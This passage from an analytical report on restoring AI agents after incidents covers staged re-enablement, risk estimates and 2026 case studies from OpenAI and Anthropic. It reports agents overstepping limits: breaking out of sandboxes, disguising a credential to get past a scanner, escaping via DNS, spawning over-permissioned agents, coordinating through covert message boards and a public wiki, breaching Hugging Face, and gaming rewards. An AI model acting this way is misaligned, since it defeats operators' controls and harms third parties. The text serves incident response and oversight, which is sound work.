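Developers of self-driving cars have faced the same problem on a far larger scale. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that it would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that a type of car is no deadlier than the average American driver. According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

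One option is to make a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests might supply only about 1,000 flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. Feasible testing could not cover that many flights, but it may be enough to support confidence in a few aircraft for six months. Experience from those six months then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

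Bishop and colleagues calculate how much future operation a period without accidents can justify. They start from the assessors' confidence that the system has no faults, and assume the worst about everything they don't know, including q. In one example, the assessors start out 80% confident that the system has no faults and want to be 90% confident that the next period will have no accidents. Past operation without an accident then justifies about three times as much future operation, so one test car that has driven safely for a month would justify running three cars for another month.

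The firm also starts at 80%, since p is 20%. Under this rule, a day without an accident with one user would justify three users the next day, then 12, then 48, and 192 on the fifth day. This is much faster than 266 days, mainly because the standard is looser. At 90% confidence, each step may carry up to a 10% chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of up to $200,000, while three ordinary users gain only $1,200 in a day. The method is sound, but the firm would have to choose its confidence level with C in mind, and would probably want far more than 90%. Under the same method, a single accident reduces the confidence to zero.

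A pilot can also reveal near misses, which *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends monitoring. If near misses are much more common than accidents, finding and correcting their causes can build confidence faster than losses occur. For an agent, a near miss might be a deletion that the database refused, or a command that the user cancelled just in time. Administrators would learn more about the repair from two such events in a week than from a week with none.

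Jones and colleagues go further by estimating the probability that each request leads the model to a harmful output, which can be small without being zero. They then extrapolate from the ten requests with the highest probabilities to a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but it may be too imprecise for the firm, whose decision about the deadline user changes when q changes by a factor of five. The misuse tests also concerned text about dangerous substances, so a firm would first have to show that the method also works for agents changing a live database.

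### Where the model can mislead

Every result so far depends on p, which is somebody's opinion. People who have just spent a night repairing a system tend to be optimistic about it, and even a careful opinion leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides. If engineers calculate a risk of one in ten million but are only 90% sure of the calculation, and the risk would be one in a hundred if they were wrong, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

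The same happens to the firm. Suppose its engineers put p at 2% if their diagnosis is right, and are 90% sure of the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the fault is still there, so p is 100%. Overall, p is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%, which is too high for general restoration even though the engineers sincerely believe in 2%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough prior assessments turned out to be badly wrong, and an agent repaired this morning has had much less scrutiny than either.

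The model also wrongly treats session-hours as independent and interchangeable, when the risk depends on what each person does with the agent and when. Suppose only five of the 200 people do the kind of work that triggers the fault. If the administrators pick twenty people at random for a pilot, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is among them. The pilot could then run for years without an incident and provide no evidence about how the agent behaves for those five. Likewise, no number of incident-free hours in the middle of the month will reveal a fault that appears only when the accounts close at the end. Google advises engineers to make a canary long enough to cover at least one complete unit of work, and for an agent that may mean waiting for the overnight jobs it has scheduled.

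Evidence from one group therefore transfers only partly to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an autonomous-vehicle example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting count as much as about 120 in the setting that matters. The ratio is specific to that example, but a similar reduction is plausible when programmers have tested the agent and the finance team wants to use it next.

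The agent may also change during the pilot if the vendor updates the model or the harness. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions methods for applying evidence from before a change to the changed system. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption would be false after a failed repair, so the firm can't use it to show that the repair worked.

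Restoring the agent for one user may restore more than one agent's worth of risk, because T counts running agents, not people. If the deadline user has 25 of them working in parallel, a day's use is 200 session-hours and the expected loss is about $38,000, nearly five times the gain. Agents can also affect each other through shared state. If one finds a way around a restriction and writes it into a shared notes file, q rises for every later session that reads the file. People without the agent can still be harmed, because they use the same system. Google warns of this in canary releases, where the new version can harm users of the old one through shared infrastructure. Li and colleagues assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's results, so an administrator would have to change their method before using it here.

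Finally, the person who gets the agent may be riskier than average. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, users did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. In separate data from customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

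An administrator who makes an exception for someone with urgent, difficult work may well choose an expert who supervises the agent by stepping in when something looks wrong. Stepping in can work well for a bad edit, but it won't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. If the deadline user's q is ten times the average, the expected loss for the day is about $15,700, and restoring that user's access, the only restoration that had looked clearly worthwhile, loses money.

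### Keeping everything off, or restoring everyone

One reason to keep the agent off for everyone, including the user with the deadline, is that it has just done serious damage and nobody has properly tested the repair, so q could easily be high enough to make even one session too risky. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* argues that developers should not put a car they suspect is unsafe on the road and then wait for fatal crashes before acting. The losses from waiting are also easier to predict. A missed deadline costs the firm $8,000, whereas the $2 million is a guess that could be far too low, especially if the agent can destroy backups or expose customers' data.

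People who want the agent back for everyone can point to the cost of the shutdown, which grows every day and rarely appears in an incident report. The opportunity cost that Li and colleagues describe for releasing useful software slowly also applies to restoring an agent. After the deadline, the firm loses $80,000 for each working day without the agent (200 people × 8 hours × $50), and some of those people will turn to tools that nobody monitors. The danger may also be modest. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls and could not see everything the agents did. At that average rate, an agent that makes several hundred tool calls a day would still take a few irreversible actions daily.

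There is a stronger argument for speed. If a fault has survived and 200 people use the agent with q at 0.0005, there is a 98% chance that the fault will strike within a working week. Restoring people slowly without learning anything would mostly postpone the failure. The expected loss can't exceed $400,000 however long the agent runs, and the firm earns that much in five days when everyone uses it. So if nobody is testing the repair, another week off costs the firm $400,000 and leaves p at 20%.

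The disagreement is therefore largely about whether keeping the agent off will lower p. If testing would lower it from 20% to 4%, the firm would save an expected $320,000, enough to cover four days without the agent. If the damage would cost $20 million instead of $2 million, the same tests would justify a wait of 40 days.

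## Restoring access in stages

The firm can run some of its tests on a copy of the shared system, where a failure costs almost nothing. Other tests need real users and live data. A staged re-enablement starts with the harmless tests and lets the agent do a little more each time the evidence supports it. For the 200-person firm, it could have six stages:

| Stage | What opens the next gate | What sends the agent back |
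|---|---|---|
| Offline replay: the agent repeats the task that went wrong, on a copy | Many runs without the harmful action, and controls that catch it when testers provoke it | The harmful action recurs, or the controls miss it |
| Read-only use: the agent can look at live data but change nothing | Proposed changes that its users would have made themselves | An attempt to write, or to read data the task doesn't need |
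| Approval of each action: a person confirms every change before it happens | Few rejected proposals, and approvers who catch bad ones that testers plant | A proposal that would have repeated the incident, or a planted one that gets approval |
| Small group | One full cycle of the group's work, with no unexplained difference between the shared system and a good copy | Damage, a near miss or a monitor that stops working |
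| Wider groups | The same evidence for each new kind of work | The same events in any group |
| Everyone | No further gate, but monitoring continues | A new incident, or an untested change to the model or harness |

The administrators should replace words such as "many" and "few" with numbers before they begin. How far back the agent goes after a failure depends on what failed. If a monitor crashes, the administrators can suspend the agent, fix the monitor and resume at the same stage. If the agent tries to delete a live table, they should send it back to the replay and add the attempted deletion to the cases it has to pass.

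At the firm, an agent must pass tests to get through a gate, no matter how long it has been switched off. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that slowing down should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard rather than imposing a fixed delay.

It can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, according to a presentation by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel recommends that, before deploying a system, organisations write a short-term containment plan for what to do with it during those weeks. For some agents, the plan could be to stay at the read-only stage, so that people can still make limited use of them during the investigation.

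### Replaying the failure

A clean replay is weaker evidence of a fix for an AI agent than for ordinary software, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. In ordinary software, as Microsoft explains in a post on responding to AI incidents, the same input produces the same fault, so responders can try the input again to show that a fix works. Suppose an unrepaired agent has a 30% chance of repeating the damage in each replay. It would pass one replay 70% of the time, but ten in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

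The administrators also need to know whether the agent still attempts the harmful action and whether the new controls would stop it. If they run every replay with the controls on, they may see no damage and not know why. Running some replays without the controls is better, but this is acceptable only because the agent is working on a copy and has no live credentials.

In a case it disclosed on 20 July 2026, OpenAI used a replay as the main test before restoring access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but its persistence also caused the failures. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, whereas this one often kept looking for a way around it.

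In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It openly told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

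OpenAI paused internal use and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It found that a model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. It discovered that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, so it trained this model to retain them. It also built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who can then inspect what the model has done.

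OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access based on these results. It had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards by the time it published the account, several weeks after access resumed.

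OpenAI gave three examples of what the safeguards had missed. The model started another agent with looser permissions than the task needed. It explored other machines under its owner's account without a good reason, and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. It also issued a command that would have ended every process it could stop on its machine, but the command timed out. "Low-severity" may fairly describe the outcomes, since little or nothing happened. But the last command did no harm only because it failed, and administrators deciding whether to restore an agent should count it as a near miss.

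The replay is better evidence than a quiet pilot because it tested the safeguards on situations known to cause trouble. It is hard to know how much better, because OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share that the safeguards caught. OpenAI also noted that the model might not attempt the same thing in a rerun. If there were 20 cases and the safeguards missed two, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Even if they caught all 20, it could be as high as 14%.

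A user who thinks the monitor has raised a false alarm can also let the model continue. This is sensible for most alarms, since the user knows the task and a monitor that nobody can overrule would waste a lot of work. But the user also wants the task finished, so a firm could let users dismiss minor alarms and require a second person to approve dismissing any that involve credentials or a shared system. The firm should also repeat the replay whenever someone adjusts the monitor, because a result from a stricter version may not hold for a looser one. OpenAI made its first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

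### What has to work before live access

After the replay, the agent can affect something real for the first time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices, one of which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. The agencies call the systems concerned "super intelligence", or SI. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

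National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the restart conditions. Before an agent resumes, the organisation should:

- rebuild from verified versions of the model weights, harness code, container images and tool settings
- patch or report every vulnerability that the agent exploited
- check that the monitors, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work
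- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- record the decision to resume and the remaining risk that it has accepted, and prepare an after-action report

Senior leaders also have to be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These conditions are sensible, and most would suit the 200-person firm. They cover what an organisation should check but not how much evidence is enough, so two laboratories could satisfy them after very different amounts of testing. Recording the accepted risk helps, because a leader who has to sign a statement such as "we replayed the incident twice" may ask for more replays.

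Checking that a monitor works is difficult. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) examines a September 2026 case in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS lookups. In arguing that the experiment could be run safely, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, but when OpenAI reviewed the logs, it found other requests that had received outside replies saying that the service had shut down. The monitor had sometimes treated these as failed attempts because the model learned nothing useful, although any outside reply showed that the model had reached the internet.

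OpenAI also had a detector for suspicious DNS traffic, but its settings excluded the environment where the agent was running. The detector could have passed a test anywhere else. Administrators should therefore trigger an alarm in the environment the agent will return to, with the settings that will be in use there.

The ability to stop the agent also needs testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an organisation should give agents no system access until a stand-down drill has shown that they stop, and that the drill should include agents working as a team. For the firm, this means repeating the drill on the rebuilt agent before the read-only stage.

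The guide has some gaps for a firm that only uses agents. The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. This excludes actions that result from a prompt injection, which is hostile text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. The firm should still replay such a case, since the damage to its database is the same whoever gave the instruction.

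TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, argues that the NIST guide's monitoring layers cover the model, harness, host and network but omit identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument, and the guide does cover credentials elsewhere, for instance in its advice to limit agents' access. But the objection is sound for a firm whose vendor hosts the agent. The vendor holds the record of what the agent did, while the firm has the logs of its own database and login service, so the firm should base its decision to restore each stage of access on records that it can read and the agent can't alter.

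### Read-only use and approval of each action

At the read-only stage, the agent works on live data, but its database credential only allows reading. Telling the agent not to change anything isn't enough, because it can misread or forget the instruction. Users give the agent their normal tasks, and it lists the changes it would make. At the end of the day, the users compare the list with what they did themselves.

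If the agent tries to write and is refused, the attempt does no harm, but it shows that the agent didn't understand the limit or didn't keep to it. The administrators should find out which before moving to the next stage, where a person's approval may be all that prevents the change.

Read-only access can still cause harm if the agent sends out what it reads. In September, OpenAI's agent had to identify the author of a public blog post. After a successful test question, it sent 18 more questions to the outside chatbot, and Zinner reports that 14 contained clues about the author. The clues came from a public post, but the agent could have sent a customer's address the same way. The firm should therefore restrict the agent's network connection before letting it read anything confidential.

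Another risk is that an agent moved from the copy to live data may believe it is still working on the copy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) helps to explain this risk. Anthropic reported in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it open. Anthropic's preliminary investigation suggests that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.

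The firm could recreate this problem by accident. During the replays, somebody may tell the agent that it is working on a copy and can't break anything. If that sentence is still in the prompt or the saved notes when the agent moves to the live system, the agent has a false reason to be careless. The firm can easily avoid this by starting the read-only stage with new notes and a prompt that somebody has read through.

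At the approval stage, the agent can propose changes, but the harness holds each one until a person confirms it. This gives strong protection as long as people read what they approve. If an agent proposes 300 changes a day and each takes 20 seconds to review, the reviews take 100 minutes, and few people will give the last proposal as much attention as the first. Approvers also need to see the recent sequence of actions, not just the latest one.

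Anthropic found a weakness of this kind in its own reviews. Its automated monitors flag training environments that might reward a model for cheating, and a person then decides whether each flag is correct. Reviewers sometimes dismissed flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A manager with a deadline could make the same mistake as these specialists.

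The firm can measure how often approvers miss bad proposals by planting a few, such as deleting the wrong table, and having the harness discard them whatever the approver decides. If approvers reject only 1% of real proposals but all the planted ones, the agent is probably behaving well. If they miss half the planted ones, the administrators can learn very little about the agent from the 1% rate and should change the approval process.

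The firm can stop requiring approval for some actions before others. In April, NSA (2026) announced guidance on agents, issued jointly with Australian and other agencies. It asks organisations, in a passage quoted by TinyFish, to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains. Following this guidance, the firm could drop approval for edits that one command can undo but keep it for deletions, payments and messages to customers, perhaps permanently. Approvers would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

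### From a small group to everyone

The small group should include people whose work uses the repaired part of the agent. If the agent does monthly work, this stage should last through at least one month-end. Days without an incident are weak evidence that the repair worked, so the administrators should also count near misses, including refused deletions that no user noticed.

Software can watch for some of these events. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends recording how each agent normally behaves and automatically isolating any that deviates too far. The system captures evidence before isolating the agent, and people can override it. This would send an agent back within minutes, without waiting for someone to feel sure enough to interrupt a colleague.

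After a repair, the firm cannot fully rely on its old record of the agent's normal behaviour. An agent with a narrower credential will have some requests refused for the first time, so monitoring based on the old record will raise false alarms. The record may also count the behaviour that caused the incident as normal, if the agent had done the same thing harmlessly for months. The firm can use the read-only and approval stages to build a new record under supervision before it relies on automatic isolation.

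Administrators should widen access by kind of work as well as by number of people. How the agent performs for programmers only partly predicts how it will perform for the finance team, so that team should have its own short read-only period. When something goes wrong in one group, that group should return to an earlier stage, and so should the others until the administrators can show that they don't share the cause.

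The agent can be restored for everyone without getting all its old permissions back. If 50 people have used it for a month with a credential that can't delete shared tables, and nobody has needed one that can, there is little reason to bring back the old credential for the other 150.

The administrators can't move through these stages faster than the repair progresses. Microsoft also divides the repair into stages. In the first hour, its responders reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and extend the protection, using automation to cover thousands of items. They then fix the problem at its source, which takes longer. After each stage, they keep monitoring under varied conditions, because one passed test is weak evidence about a system whose behaviour varies.

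Microsoft's distinction between a temporary block and a lasting fix is useful for agents too, although its advice covers AI systems in general and much of it concerns harmful content and people who deliberately seek it out. A filter that blocks the exact command that caused the incident may justify a replay or some read-only use later the same day. It can't justify general restoration, because the agent could do the same damage with a different command. Wider groups should normally wait until the underlying cause is fixed.

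### Restoring one workload at a time

Laboratories have mostly restored agents by workload rather than by user. After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and the broad inference pause that followed, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure route for running code. It then reviewed each workload separately, and some resumed under the new controls while others needed further changes first. The equivalent at the firm would be to give everyone a safer, less capable version of the agent on the second day and review each team's extra needs afterwards.

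According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company restored access separately, with each restoration subject to limits on the environment, network and prompt, along with monitoring and review. The security test in which the breach began stayed off, and OpenAI didn't automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests. The company had moved much faster earlier in July. It resumed cyber tests two days after finding that agents had compromised an internal service, and agents reached the public internet again the next day.

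OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads into the new, stricter environments first. This is reasonable, since the results of such work can improve the safeguards for everything else. But safety tests can be dangerous to run, and the July breach came from tests that OpenAI ran with some protections off to see the model's full ability. Giving these workloads priority is therefore sound as long as they must meet the same standard of evidence as the others. OpenAI describes the priority as an order of migration.

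OpenAI also resumed training in stages, with smaller runs before larger ones. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI was using smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads involving cyber research or the then-unreleased Astra also remained off until they could meet the tougher standard.

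Each restored workload also needed more computing, because monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. The Next Web notes that OpenAI won't charge customers for this and didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors. If monitoring covered half of all inference, it would add about 10% to the computing used for inference overall. A laboratory that doesn't include this extra computing in its restart plan will run short when it has the most workloads to restore.

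Anthropic took a similar approach after its own incidents. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model, which lets the user decide whether to continue. The difference makes sense because ending one of thousands of cyber test runs loses little, while ending an employee's session could lose days of work.

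Internal tests resumed with the classifier and stronger isolation for high-risk cyber environments. External tests resumed after Anthropic set conditions for the organisations that run them. By default, the test environment should have no internet access except to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape it, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. The same check would suit the firm's replays, because if the copy lacks a file that the task needs, the agent may misbehave for a reason unrelated to the original fault.

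Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending an updated classifier. Outsiders can assess the restart more easily because Anthropic gave reasons both for what it had restarted and for what it kept paused. The evidence still comes from Anthropic itself, although it was planning an independent review of the incidents with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

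In an earlier freeze, in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the system behind them and required every environment it had fixed to pass a new certification before use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. These environments were already in use, and no incident had forced anyone to check them. An organisation that restarts everything except the part that failed may restart similar faults elsewhere.

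### Restarting the work with a different model

OpenAI faced another restart after the DNS escape of 20 September. According to Zinner, it paused all training, evaluation and inference involving tool use by its most capable models, and the pause was still in force when he wrote on 28 September. OpenAI said that before starting a new training run, it would verify that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It described two independent layers of DNS blocking, with requests limited to approved domains and record types, and new alerts for suspicious lookups. It gave less detail about the failed shutdown.

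The restart conditions were clearest about the route the agent had used and vaguest about the stop that hadn't worked. Control Room may have provided part of the missing fix in November. Clubic reported that Control Room then covered all experiments on the most advanced models, which suggests that some of the paused work had restarted, but it is unclear which work or on what evidence.

OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. The training had already penalised the escape correctly, but the model had escaped anyway, and closing the DNS route would not have changed what it had learned. Anthropic made a smaller correction in February, when it saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during training. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from a saved version that hadn't yet learned the behaviour. This works only if someone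 can tell when the behaviour began. Otherwise, a fresh run is safer, although it discards more work.

Training a model to repair a fault can also teach it to hide the fault, a risk that ordinary software doesn't have. If trainers penalise only the escapes that a monitor catches, the model may learn to escape in ways that the monitor misses. The government guide therefore calls for "training-safe recovery" (quoted in National Law Review), which neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic modified its classifier for reinforcement learning to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

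The 200-person firm can't retrain its vendor's model, but it may be able to choose which version it gets back. An older version might lack the fault but also lack protections the vendor has added since. A newer one might behave better overall, but the firm's earlier replay results wouldn't apply to it. In either case, the agent should start again at the offline replay. The firm already has the copy of the system, the recorded incident and the planted cases, so the second attempt should take much less time than the first.

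## OpenAI's test environment in June and July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face began within days of a restart. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes several earlier occasions when its staff could have stopped the agents involved, and what the staff did each time.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which fetches software from the internet and stores it for reuse. Many research workloads used the same credential for it. Each sandbox therefore had access to a service that other sandboxes could also reach and that was connected to the internet.

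### The signals of May and June

The trouble began on 12 May, during ordinary training. An agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it saved a note on the package service asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own. The shared credential already let them write to the service, so they could use it as a message board without exploiting a security flaw. On 26 May, they exploited a flaw in the service and reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

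Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it, and the work continued. As a narrow fix, OpenAI could have given each experiment its own copy of the package service, so that its agents could not leave notes there for agents in other experiments. Pausing training would have been far more disruptive, but it might have mattered more, because the model that did most of the damage in July was partly trained while the message board and the internet connection were available. That model was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run.

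On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained full control of the package service and created two accounts with full rights. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network connections that accept traffic. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to post messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

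OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The responders knew which test was responsible and roughly what its agents were doing, but they apparently hadn't found the new accounts. If OpenAI had ended the run, it would have lost one set of results, but those accounts would have remained for any later agent that found the credentials. Taking the package service offline, as OpenAI did eight days later, would have interrupted a lot of unrelated research. It would also have happened about two days before the first confirmed case of agents running their own commands on the service.

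Neither stop would have fixed the separate flaw that agents used in July, which nobody at OpenAI knew about. A stop would probably have helped mainly by requiring somebody to explain the message board before the test restarted. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what OpenAI conceded, which was only that some signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is also easier to interpret now than it was then. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, or how many were false alarms.

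### The repair of 5 to 7 July

OpenAI stopped the agents only after their heavy use of the package service brought it down late on 4 July. While restoring the service the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, altered settings and scripts that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review done with the research group Redwood Research, adds that OpenAI paused some evaluations.

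By 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after opening the incident, responders had a new copy of the service online. It started empty, so agents could no longer read the old messages. Responders removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes that the agents had exploited and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and cyber tests resumed.

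The server repair was good, but it did not contain the incident. The new service could still fetch material from the internet, and agents soon found another flaw that let them out. Although nobody knew about that flaw on 7 July, OpenAI had recent evidence that its agents could discover new ones, because an agent had found the June flaw when it was also unknown.

The message board could return as well. METR found that the permissions agents needed to install packages also let them create folders on the service, and after the restart they wrote their messages in the folder names. A patch for the June flaw could not prevent this, because the service normally allowed agents to create folders.

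OpenAI's table of events lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. This is some evidence that the known route was closed, but OpenAI doesn't say who made the attempts. If agents made them, at least one was still trying to get out the day before the restart.

The repair also left the agents' tasks unchanged, so agents still had the same motive to get around the rules. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

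Agents had also been using a German programming wiki as a message board since May, so the behaviour did not depend on this package service. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*, which relays a Reuters investigation, describes a volunteer moderator who deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. When the deletions seemed to follow alphabetical order, agents made backup pages with names at the end of the alphabet. The edits stopped on 22 June, two weeks before OpenAI rebuilt its own service. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters had reported it. It is unclear whether anyone working on the July repair knew about the wiki, but the case illustrates that deleting messages achieves little while the agents can still write new ones.

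### Why the message board went unrecognised

OpenAI writes that in early July the existence of the board, and the significance of agents communicating with each other, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Others in the company had already seen the messages, including the internal team in May and the responders on 27 June. In its account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Fortune (2026) reports that the company discovered the messages and revoked the agents' ability to post them. Both accounts can be true if the responders saw the board but the leaders didn't hear about it or didn't understand what it meant.

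The evidence from 5 July also looked like an ordinary intrusion, since human attackers leave unauthorised accounts and planted scripts too. However, the messages should have raised the concern that agents could work together. OpenAI had set up the tests so that each agent would work alone, but with a message board, one agent could share a discovery with thousands of others. The group could then do more than an estimate based on one agent in its sandbox would suggest.

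A specialist in model behaviour might have seen the danger in the notes sooner than a security engineer, who might reasonably have treated them as a minor misuse of storage. OpenAI now acknowledges that behaviour like this doesn't always fit its usual safety or security categories. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. The responders had evidence of both on 27 June. They also preserved the old service's storage on 5 July, so somebody could presumably have read a sample of the messages before the restart.

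OpenAI doesn't explain why it restarted the tests on 7 July or what evidence it asked for first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the staff were in a hurry, trusted the repair or thought there was nothing left to decide. In *What Happened*, he also calls it "utterly insane" that OpenAI let the models continue training after it rebuilt the server. This is harsh on anyone who didn't know about the board, but he is right that OpenAI had repaired the server and left the models as they were.

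### What a different restart could have changed

METR reports that OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym experiments, many of which ran for several days. This was close to a general restoration for this test. OpenAI could instead have started with a small group of agents, left out the 198 unsolved tasks, limited how long each agent could work and had somebody watch the package service's outgoing traffic. It compiled the figures on unsolved tasks after the breach, so it may not have known on 7 July which tasks to remove, but the other precautions didn't depend on those figures.

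A small trial might have exposed the new route to the internet. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and an agent reached a public website three hours later. Far fewer agents could have taken much longer to get out, but this escape didn't depend on the new message board, which didn't exist yet.

The same trial would have been much less likely to reveal the board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, that is 6% of them, so a trial with ten agents would have included fewer than one of these users on average. The trial's actual chances were even lower, because most of the 1,200 joined after finding other agents' messages, and a trial that small might have had no messages to find. Administrators who restart agents in large numbers therefore also need a full-scale test in a closed copy of the environment with no route to the real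 internet.

A wider stop would have removed the package service altogether, as OpenAI did after the breach. Agents could not have used it to get out on 8 July, though they might have found another route. Many research jobs could not have installed software until OpenAI built a replacement, such as a server with a fixed set of approved packages and no internet connection. OpenAI says its original controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. But its own agents had taken over the service by 5 July, which should have led OpenAI to give security more weight.

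### From 8 to 13 July

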